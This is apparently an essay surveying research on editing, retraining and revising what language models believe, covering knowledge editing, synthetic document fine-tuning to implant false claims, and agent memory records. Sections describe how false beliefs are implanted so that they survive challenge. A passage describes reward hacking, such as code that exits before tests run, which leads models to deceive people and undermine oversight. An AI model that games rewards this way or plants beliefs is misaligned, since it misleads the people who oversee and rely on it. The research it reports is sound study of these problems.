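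Consolidation alone raised AlphaEdit's score from 18.7% to 50.4%, and the full procedure raised it to 73.5%. Consolidation raised an unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the edit had put something into the weights that the model wasn't using when it generated text freely. Questions that combine an edited fact with another remained hard, with 24.2% answered correctly when two facts were involved. Consolidation also can't repair a model that editing has badly damaged. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5 7B's score to zero on one dataset, and the score was still zero after consolidation.

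Companies keep training their models after release, so an edit also has to survive unrelated training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared 254 combinations of models, editing methods and further training. How well the edits survived varied widely. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 99.1% of the time, and full fine-tuning on common-sense questions lowered that only to 98.7%. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, a lighter form of fine-tuning lowered Llama 2's rate from 93.2% to 50.5%.

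Among the cases that Cheng and colleagues report edit by edit, the worst was AlphaEdit on GPT-J, where 25.3% of successful edits failed after fine-tuning. The average success score in that case fell from 90% to 50%. That drop is too large for the two figures to measure the same thing, so 25.3% may not be an upper limit on the damage.

AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit, to protect other facts, writes into directions that those facts don't use. Later training can then overwrite those directions freely, because doing so doesn't make the model any worse at the text it is training on.

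Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the old belief. One model said that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Paris. An edit changed this to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model said London. No operation in AGM theory works this way, since a believer who gives up a sentence doesn't acquire an unrelated one in its place. An edit can also start working late. After an edit meant to make the model give Darrieux's mother tongue as English, it answered "United States". It answered "English" only after fine-tuning, perhaps because the training had erased other edits that were interfering.

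### Reasoning from an edited fact

The most encouraging results come from asking edited models questions in the ordinary way. Ye and colleagues explain that success on one prompt guarantees little because an edit specifies the answer to only one question. Many settings of the weights give that answer but can differ on everything else, and details of the method determine which of them the model ends up with. When they lowered only MEMIT's learning rate, from 0.5 to 0.01, it beat a more elaborate method designed to stop edits from spreading too far. Most researchers had copied the old value without examining it.

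Earlier tests gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the office a certain man's father held, and checked the next words. Ye and colleagues instead asked models about such facts as a user would in a chat. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edited fact. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 65.8 after a ROME edit, against 6.4 without one. Most answers were at the extremes, with 56.7% scoring 100 and 24.2% scoring 0. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the model worked through the facts one at a time.

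The model recalled the edited fact and drew the consequence while answering, so the edit did not need to reach every consequence in advance. A belief base leaves consequences to be derived in much the same way. If an edit corrects Schrems's birth year, a model that reasons can work out his age from it. However, the same models still gave the new object when asked unrelated questions about the subject. Qwen3.5 9B did so in 67% of the ROME cases under the old style of testing.

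### Poor methods, incoherent models or no belief to edit?

Hase and colleagues point out that an edit may fail to spread because the method is poor, because the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, or because the assumption that it aims at consistency is wrong. Testing different methods on the same model separates some of these explanations. Consolidation nearly tripled AlphaEdit's score on Llama, and a better learning rate improved MEMIT, so poor methods account for much of the failure.

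Results also vary by model when the editing method stays the same. With MEMIT, scores on combined questions in chat rose from about 47 for a model with half a billion parameters to about 60 for Qwen3.5 9B. Four models is a small sample, but the trend fits what one would expect if an edit relies on the model's own reasoning to spread. The model in the Bayesian test was capable of almost no such reasoning, so its 1% result is probably weak evidence of what an edit would do in the best current systems.

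Better methods and models may still not be enough, because a fact doesn't seem to be stored in only one place. Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not edited, and the share of successful edits still fell to 60%. They also conclude that this removes more edits than training every layer, but they give conflicting figures for the latter. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Their experiments show that changing one layer can change an answer, but not that the old fact was stored only in that layer, and the true-or-false test suggests that it was often stored elsewhere too.

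This counts against the idea that a belief is an entry an engineer can overwrite. It is less of a problem for the dispositional view, on which believing that Darrieux spoke French means having many tendencies to speak and reason accordingly. An edit that changes only some of these tendencies leaves a model that doesn't clearly believe either version. People can be in that state too, for instance when they have moved house but still write their old postcode.

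A correction like the one Schrems wants is difficult in practice because the edit may not change text that the model has memorised separately. A capable model might calculate his age correctly from an edited year of birth but still repeat the old year in a memorised biographical sketch. The editor would have to find that sketch, and any others like it, by prompting the model.

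## Does further training change what a model believes?

With further training, a developer doesn't have to find every memorised text that repeats the wrong birthday for Max Schrems. The developer can generate thousands of texts that give the right date and train the model on them, and training adjusts whichever weights affect the answer.

This looks like an alternative to belief revision, because it seems to rebuild the believer instead of correcting a belief. But AGM theory only relates old beliefs and new information to the resulting beliefs, and leaves open how a believer gets from one to the other. Retraining could therefore be a way of carrying out a revision, if the model ends up believing the new claim, adjusts whatever depended on the old one, and keeps the rest. (Hofweber and colleagues would still regard it as something that happens to the model from outside.)

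### Training on a world where the claim is true

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training can change what a model believes. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. One of their claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with reasons for it and some of its consequences. This partly solves a problem Hase and colleagues raised about edits, which is that a single sentence is consistent with many possible worlds. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The description can specify which. A language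 model then lists types of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises each one once.

This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim. Slocum and colleagues mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document, which makes the model less likely to bring up the topic where it doesn't belong. The model then trains on the mixture by predicting the next token, as it did in pre-training.

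They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What the model has already learnt |
|---|---|---|
| Event after its training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Event before its training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
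| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science that contradicts it |

For comparison, the researchers tried to implant the same claims with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, an instruction given to the model before every conversation. They had Claude write 20 prompts for each claim and kept the most convincing one.

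### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the original training. They measure it by testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

Researchers tested whether models would use a false claim in tasks that depended on it but didn't mention it. A model given the false claim about cakes had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and skipped ambiguous answers. Prompting and synthetic documents both made models use the claim in most of these tasks, though less often for egregious claims,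 while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. The false claim about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep a false claim when challenged. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, except for some of the egregious claims, and often argued back with details from the invented world.

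Longer reasoning made little difference either. Qwen3 32B, trained on six of the claims, kept them about equally often whether it answered immediately or reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Models rarely reversed conclusions they reached early in their reasoning, whether true or false. Their resistance to challenge may therefore come as much from a general tendency not to reconsider as from the strength of the implanted belief.

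For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had been prompted or trained. A prompted model can pass this test and then abandon the claim under pressure, so the probe result alone is weak evidence of belief.

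A stricter test looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and implanted truths. It used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together, plus 20 claims that were not implanted. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of these 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes identified, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes might have detected those instead.

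Implanted beliefs break down most often when they contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There is no simple answer to whether the model believed the law, and the same is true of an edited model that asserts a fact when it is worded one way and denies it when it is worded another.

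*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the training implanted a belief is as hard as checking whether any model has one, and that a model may still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this by telling a model without this training to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, so the trained models were doing more than ordinary pretending.

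### Why many documents succeed where one sentence fails

AlphaEdit links a subject to a new object, so it suits "The capital of France is Rome" better than a story with several parts. To adapt it, Slocum and colleagues broke each description into single sentences. One sentence gave the margin by which Kansas voters had supposedly passed a 2022 abortion amendment that they actually rejected. If the sentence uses only the phrase "the amendment", the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. If it includes the full context, the internal state that AlphaEdit uses as its key also contains that context, so the edit no longer attaches cleanly to the subject. Generating many more versions of each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

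The number of documents also matters. Beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. How widely the model applied a belief also depended on the variety of the documents. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. When all the documents paraphrased the same description, the model answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as it did with more varied documents, but used the claim much less in related tasks.

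A likely explanation is that varied documents already spell out many of the false claim's consequences. An oven manual, a recipe and a safety guide each apply the false temperature to a different problem, and a model that predicts all of them well probably represents that temperature as a general fact about baking. After an edit that changes one sentence, the model has to infer those consequences itself.

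Training also worked better for claims the model already found more plausible. On most tests, the model's probability of giving the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. This resembles entrenchment, since claims that conflict with firmly held beliefs are harder to implant. But an entrenchment ranking determines which of two conflicting beliefs to give up, whereas here training on enough documents can often implant even a claim the model found implausible.

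The documents also don't affect the model the way testimony should. Slocum and colleagues changed the people and institutions in them to make them look more or less credible, and found no strong effect. A rational believer would trust a national laboratory more than an anonymous website, and would notice that all 40,000 documents came from one description. The model seems to have responded mostly to how often it saw the claim and in how many settings.

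In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe the claim. In AGM terms, the developer revises by ¬p and gets a model that believes p. A developer who wanted ChatGPT to stop calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer should therefore be wary of training it on thousands of articles that retell the story to deny it. Articles about his actual life would probably be safer.

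### Beliefs that don't guide later learning

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns afterwards. The experiment used reward hacking, in which a model collects a reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that exits before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, meaning they also deceive people or undermine oversight in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting can prevent the broader misalignment.

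Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find flaws in their systems. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied this view in related contexts and defended it in debate, so it did well on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. They next used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which taught the model to reward hack.

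Training on the synthetic documents did not protect the model from misalignment. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. A plain instruction in the prompt during reinforcement learning prevented the wider misalignment, even in models that had trained on the documents. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learnt to reward hack adopted those views. They conclude that the method can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

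As with Abe and Bob, two models could give the same answers about reward hacking today and still learn different things from the same later training. The tests of belief depth miss this difference because they measure what a model says and does before that training. However, the result may not extend to simple facts, because whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of value. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, tested only isolated factual claims.

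### Is training a form of belief revision?

In *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, Aravanis (2025) argues formally that training some very simple neural networks is a form of belief change. Each network has binary inputs and a single binary output. Its belief set consists of a sentence that is true for exactly the combinations of inputs that make the network output 1, together with everything that follows from that sentence.

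In one example, a network with inputs a, b and c learns to answer 1 when at least two of them are 1. Training took it through four belief sets:

| Stage | Inputs answered with 1 | Sentence behind the belief set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight | Only logical truths | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | All except 000 | a ∨ b ∨ c | 5 of 8 |
| 3 | All except 000 and 001 | a ∨ b | 6 of 8 |
| 4 | The four with at least two 1s | (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) | 8 of 8 |

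An earlier theorem covers each single update of the network's weights. If K is the belief set before the update and K′ the one after, there are always two sentences φ₁ and φ₂ such that

K′ = (K ∗ φ₁) ÷ φ₂

The operations in this theorem are crude, because the revision discards every old belief whenever the new sentence contradicts any of them. Aravanis proves that less crude operations, which also satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision, can describe a whole training run. The proof also assumes, in effect, that the network changes its answer to any given input at most once during training. Aravanis notes that nothing guarantees this, though it held in the example above and in a network that learnt to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

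These theorems are correct but show less than they seem to. The single-update theorem shows that AGM operations can describe the result of training, but not that training responds rationally to its data. In the step from stage 2 to stage 3, φ₁ is a ∨ b, and φ₂ is a logical truth, so the contraction removes nothing. But the information that a or b is true was not in the training data, which consisted of the same eight labelled cases at every stage. The proof obtains φ₁ by comparing the belief sets before and after the update. The same construction works for any two belief sets, so suitable sentences would exist even if an engineer replaced all the weights with random numbers.

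Extending the mapping to a language model would also change what the mapping describes. Text can be written in zeros and ones, so in principle someone could write a sentence that is true of exactly the texts after which the model favours "Oslo". But that sentence would be about strings of text, while the belief that matters is about where a report comes from. The mapping also reduces each output to yes or no, which discards the probabilities a language model produces.

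In *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues build a learning method out of belief revision. They drop the Success postulate and require only that a believer eventually accept information it receives often enough. Each possible situation has a whole-number rank, where 0 is the most plausible. New information makes the situations that contradict it one rank less plausible relative to those that fit it.

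Suppose a believer ranks "the report comes from Oslo" at 0 and "it comes from elsewhere" at 2, and keeps receiving messages that it comes from elsewhere. After the first message, the ranks are 0 and 1, so the believer still thinks the report comes from Oslo. After the second, both ranks are 0, and the believer has no view. After the third, the ranks are 1 and 0, and the believer thinks the report comes from elsewhere.

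This approach is much closer to synthetic document fine-tuning than standard AGM revision is, because each document changes the model only slightly. It also shares fine-tuning's weakness of giving three copies of one rumour as much weight as three independent reports. In tests on sorting data into two classes, Schwind and colleagues' method did slightly better than Naive Bayes, a simple standard technique. This shows that the method can learn from data, but not that a language model's training follows its rules.

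### Models that retrain on their own conclusions

In experiments from the early 2020s, Betz and Richardson had small models write down some of their beliefs, add what followed from them, and train on the result. Because the models wrote their own training text, these experiments make retraining look much more like revision. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of this work, describes what a model picks up in pre-training as hearsay, since nothing in pre-training makes it examine those views critically.

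A model might believe that Anna beat Ben in a race, Ben beat Clara and Clara beat Anna. If it writes down the first two beliefs, it can infer that Anna beat Clara. Training the model on this conclusion weakens its belief that Clara beat Anna, and after enough rounds the contradiction may disappear. Nobody has to supply the right answer or even know that the model contradicts itself.

According to *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, the models' beliefs became more informative as they became more coherent, so the models did not become consistent by giving up most of their beliefs. The paper also reports that the largest changes came where the initial beliefs were most inconsistent.

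In these experiments, the models revised their beliefs through ordinary training that changed their weights, and their own inferences determined what changed. The experiments show that this is possible, but they don't establish that it works for a chatbot, because the models knew only an artificial language. A model that firmly believes a false birth year for someone could also train itself to give an age that matches it.

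### Unlearning a false belief

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, tried to remove the false beliefs behind wrong answers. Asked which of four animals has the best camouflage in the Sahara, a model called OLMo chose the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, over the horned viper. To find the reason, Niwa and colleagues gave the model its own question and answer and had it fill in the fact that connected them. They searched for a statement b with a high value of

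P(b | question) · P(answer | question, b)

so that b was both plausible to the model and likely to lead to its answer. Here the search produced the claim that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. Niwa and colleagues then trained the model to make this statement less likely and a statement supporting the right answer more likely. The procedure resembles the Levi identity, except that the contraction and the expansion happen together.

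On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, further training led OLMo to correctly answer 86.6% of the training questions it had previously got wrong, but to miss 3.9% of those it had got right. OLMo had been right 93.1% of the time, so this amounts to about 60 corrections and 36 new mistakes per 1,000 questions. Across three sets of questions, three models lost between 4% and 11% of their right answers. Under AGM theory, a believer should give up as little as possible when revising its beliefs, and by that standard the models lost a lot.

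Accuracy on questions outside the training set rose by 2 to 4 percentage points when training targeted a belief that would explain the wrong answers, and fell when training suppressed those answers directly. This suggests that targeting an explanation helps the model more than targeting a single answer. But nobody checked whether the model held these beliefs beforehand. Because the search looks for a statement that would justify the answer, the model may have made one up in response.

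### Side effects and costs

Training a model on synthetic documents can change its unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used such documents to give models unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves. The documents often mention invented companies and people, and the models began to treat other fictional things as real. Before training, Qwen3 14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and Harry Potter a 1% chance. After training, it gave them 53% and 55%.

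The model's preferences also became less definite. When choosing between two items, its average probability of choosing the one it preferred fell from about 0.83 to 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Adding the tag Slocum and colleagues use cut the model's belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

Nutter and colleagues think the damage comes from training a finished chatbot, because the new training interferes with what it learnt after pre-training. Developers could instead add the documents earlier, but they would then have to repeat all the later training each time they wanted to test a change. As a cheaper alternative, Nutter and colleagues train the pre-trained model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the weights of the finished model:

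θ_new = θ_finished + (θ_documents − θ_pre-trained)

Implanting five false claims this way produced somewhat weaker belief in them, at 82 out of 100 instead of 93. But it avoided 73% of the drift towards believing made-up things and 94% of the loss in ability.

Training a model to say something it still disbelieves may be worse. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers to arithmetic problems and then asked it unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned replies 4% of the time after training on slightly wrong answers, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurd ones. It gave wrong answers when it had to write them itself, but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

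Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained models on false versions of single facts about recent events. For each fact, they used either answers that simply asserted the false outcome or answers that described a world in which it had happened, much as synthetic documents do. The answers describing a coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts and usually led to a deeper belief. Among models trained on bare assertions, those that still believed the truth more strongly, as measured by a probe, were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. The two kinds of data also differ in style, so the persisting belief may not fully explain the misalignment. Filters that screen training data for harmful content flagged almost none of either kind.

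A true correction that the model doesn't accept could have the same effect, because the model can't tell in advance that it is true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test this, since their true examples agreed with what the model already believed. They also didn't test synthetic document fine-tuning. Still, their results are a good reason to check both whether a retrained model repeats a correction and whether it believes it.

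None of these methods checks whether the claim is true. If OpenAI had the wrong birthday for Schrems on file, 40,000 documents would implant it as firmly as the right one. Claims are hard to implant when the model finds them implausible, so a plausible falsehood about an obscure person may take less training than the correction of a firmly held error.

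## Can a separate record of beliefs supply the missing state?

Developers can record a date outside a model's weights, where people can read and correct it, and have the model consult it. This is more direct than training the model on 40,000 documents to teach it that date. Designers of AI agents already do something like this. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes an agent's memory as an external store that the agent reads before acting and then updates. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on data infrastructure, argues that memory held in a model's weights is not explainable, while people and agents can query a store of symbols with clear meanings. It adds that agents should also record what they know to be false, such as rejected hypotheses.

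A separate record of beliefs would give the system a lasting state made of sentences. But a plain list of sentences isn't enough, as Abe and Bob showed. The record also has to show which beliefs depend on which others.

### Storing the reasons

In 1979, six years before the AGM paper, Jon Doyle published a system that keeps a separate record of beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes how a truth maintenance system labels each claim IN if it currently accepts the claim and OUT if it doesn't. It stores each claim with justifications, which list the other claims that support it. Despite the name, it doesn't check whether anything is true. Another program draws the conclusions, and the truth maintenance system keeps track of which ones still have support.

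The report from Oslo takes three lines:

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith wrote the report | Assumption |
| 2 | If Smith wrote it, it comes from Oslo | Assumption |
| 3 | The report comes from Oslo | Lines 1 and 2 |

If somebody withdraws line 1, line 3 has no reason left and goes OUT. The system doesn't conclude that the report comes from somewhere else, so this is a contraction. If an Oslo postmark had given line 3 a second reason, it would have stayed IN. The models that Park and colleagues tested often failed at this step. If Smith turns out to be the author after all, the system can bring line 3 back IN without deriving it again, because it has kept the justification.

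Suppose the report turns out not to come from Oslo. The system traces line 3 back to lines 1 and 2 and finds that one of them must be withdrawn. Simpler programs undid their most recent assumption first, even if it had nothing to do with the contradiction. Doyle's method narrows the choice to the relevant assumptions, but the system still needs something like an entrenchment ranking to choose between Smith's authorship and the rule about Oslo. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM theory gives limited guidance on where to get such a ranking. Exact AGM revision is also too slow for large collections of beliefs in the worst case.

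### A solver that overrules the model

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a lasting record of answers to a language model called Macaw. They asked the model thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. The record contains a contradiction wherever a rule's condition is marked true but its conclusion is marked false.

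A program called a MaxSAT solver then searches for the way to label every statement true or false that has the lowest total penalty. Overruling an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. In one case, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.8 for plant and 0.9 for both tree and vertebrate, and each rule has a weight of 1.

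| Answers overruled | Cost of overruling | Rule broken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No plant is a vertebrate | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.9 | None | 0.9 |
| Plant | 0.8 | Every tree is a plant | 1.8 |
| Plant and tree | 1.7 | None | 1.7 |

The solver drops "vertebrate", although the model was more confident of it than of "plant". It keeps "plant" because "tree" depends on it. The weights serve as an entrenchment ranking here, and a belief's entrenchment depends partly on its connections to other beliefs.

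The system also included up to three recorded beliefs in the prompt when asking Macaw a new question. Macaw normally answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The table gives percentages calculated after Macaw had answered all the questions. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the record satisfies. F1 measures accuracy and falls if the system rejects true statements or accepts false ones.

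| | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| With relevant reminders | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| With the solver | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| With both | 97.0 | 86.6 |

Kassner and colleagues' results do not show that consistency generally makes a system more accurate. Macaw accepted nearly all the true statements but also many false ones, including the claim that a poodle is a bathroom, so rules about what a thing cannot be were bound to remove many of its errors. Kassner and colleagues also took the rules from reference databases and checked many of them by hand, which added outside knowledge.

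*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes their later system, REFLEX, in which a larger model supplies its own rules. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, the system prompts the model for reasons. It then prompts the model to judge whether those reasons are true and whether the answer follows from them, and repeats the process for each reason. It also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. A typical question produces over 350 statements, which a solver then makes consistent. For example, the model judged it true that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle, but false that heating ice leaves a puddle. The solver changed the last judgment to true.

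REFLEX raised consistency on three sets of questions from between 86% and 88% to around 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0% and from 80.2% to 80.0%. The models and tasks differ from those in *BeliefBank*, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that REFLEX relied only on the model's own beliefs, and wrong beliefs can override correct ones. The model was highly confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver overturned its correct belief that deltas can't. BeliefBank's solver similarly marked "a rat is a cat" as true, because rats have tails and catch mice.

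REFLEX builds a new network of beliefs for each question, so it improves consistency at one time but doesn't supply a lasting state. BeliefBank's record does last, so people can correct it. In a brief test, a person corrected the errors in the record, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of those corrections. Errors in the record can affect other answers in the same way. When reminded of a recorded answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog, although it had answered correctly without the reminder.

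### Memories that were true when written

An agent's memory typically consists of notes about what users have said and done, and nobody tells the agent when a note goes out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier note out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The note about cycling was true when the agent wrote it, so the agent needs to update its memory rather than correct an error.

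The researchers asked three questions about each scenario. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second was worded as if the old fact were still true, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third was a request for a commuting plan that mentioned neither the bike nor the leg. The conversation histories were up to 150,000 tokens long.

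Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could read the whole history, scored highest among the ordinary models, with 55.2% correct overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The table shows percentages for Gemini and for CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built themselves. Some changes concern the same fact as the old note, such as a new home city, while others affect the note indirectly through a related fact, as the broken leg does.

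| System | What changed | Direct question | Old fact assumed | Request for a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Related fact | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| CUPMem | Same fact | 91 | 78 | 32 |
| CUPMem | Related fact | 89 | 75 | 43 |

When asked, Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date, but it then accepted the same fact when a user took it for granted. More recent models may do better. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a scorpion in their boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday.

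Of five existing memory systems tested on GPT-4o mini, only LightMem improved on the model's score without one, raising it from 8.7% to 17.8%. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but it still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases. The problem began when it stored the evidence. It often found the outdated note but classified only 3.3% of such notes as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the record.

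CUPMem makes this decision when new information arrives. It looks for notes that the information might affect, and a language model marks each one as current, outdated or unresolved. Later answers may rely only on current notes. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem still did badly when asked for a plan. Its other answers suggest that the record was usually right by then, but that the model failed to apply it.

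One invalid note can also invalidate others that depend on it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that publishes software. A library passed its security check because a model it uses had passed, and that model had passed because its signing key was valid. Many sessions later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked. The agent's note that the library passed doesn't mention a key, so the agent publishes the library. In simulated histories, an agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way.

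The Tether system revives Doyle's idea. It stores with each verdict the exact versions that the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads a passing verdict, Tether searches the whole record for failures among those versions and changes the verdict to "not established" if it finds one. The rate of unsafe publication fell to 0.3%, and the agent ran 37% fewer checks than one that rechecked everything.

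Doyle's system received its justifications from the program that drew the conclusions, whereas Tether needs a language model to find them in a conversation. Tether's rate of unsafe publication rose to between 9% and 22% when users stated the dependencies in different sessions from the verdicts. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, try to recover such links with a system called StateGraph. For each pair of notes that might be connected, a model judges whether one would still hold if the other didn't. For example, a note that a review at 3pm on Friday is feasible would no longer hold if the user had a flight that afternoon. StateGraph withdraws a note only if the note has no independent support and strictly depended on something that has failed.

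StateGraph was better than its researchers' own version of CUPMem at finding what a change affected, by 6.9 points for consequences one step away and 26 points for those at least three steps away. The researchers tested both on only 50 cases, which they wrote themselves. *TRACE* (2026) also relies on a model's judgment to find outdated notes, and it is not guaranteed to find every hidden dependency. When researchers gave the program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) the true dependencies, it found every statement that a retraction affected, and each search took less than a microsecond. Following dependencies is easy once they are in the record, so most of the difficulty is getting a model to record them correctly.

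These systems draw more on Doyle's work than on AGM theory, but at least one paper attempts to apply AGM-style revision to agent memory. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) cites this paper, whose title refers to "formal belief revision semantics" for memory that keeps its earlier versions.

### Correcting the record without correcting the world

*PACMI* (2026) recommends keeping outdated notes as history instead of deleting them. When software shortens an agent's history or passes a task to another agent, it can likewise keep the record of the agent's mistakes, annotate it or remove it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options.

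They took 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They kept the grid as it was at that moment, changed only the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. Beforehand, they chose up to three entries that were still missing or wrong. The score is the percentage of these entries that were right at the end.

| What the history contained | Entries right at the end |
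|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50.1 |
| The mistake and a note with no useful content | 50.6 |
| The mistake and a note identifying it and giving the right value | 65.8 |
| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 43.7 |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but one helped and the other hurt. An agent that reads that an entry is finished has no reason to return to it, even though the grid still holds the wrong value. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss was on entries other than the one in the false record. The two histories also differed in who seemed to have supplied the value and where it appeared, so whether each history was true may not fully explain why their effects differed.

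In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues intervened just after an agent working with everyday apps had changed a database. They either kept or undid the change, and independently added either a success or a failure receipt to the agent's history. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
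|---|---|---|
| Receipt for success | 28.5 | 48.8 |
| Receipt for failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |

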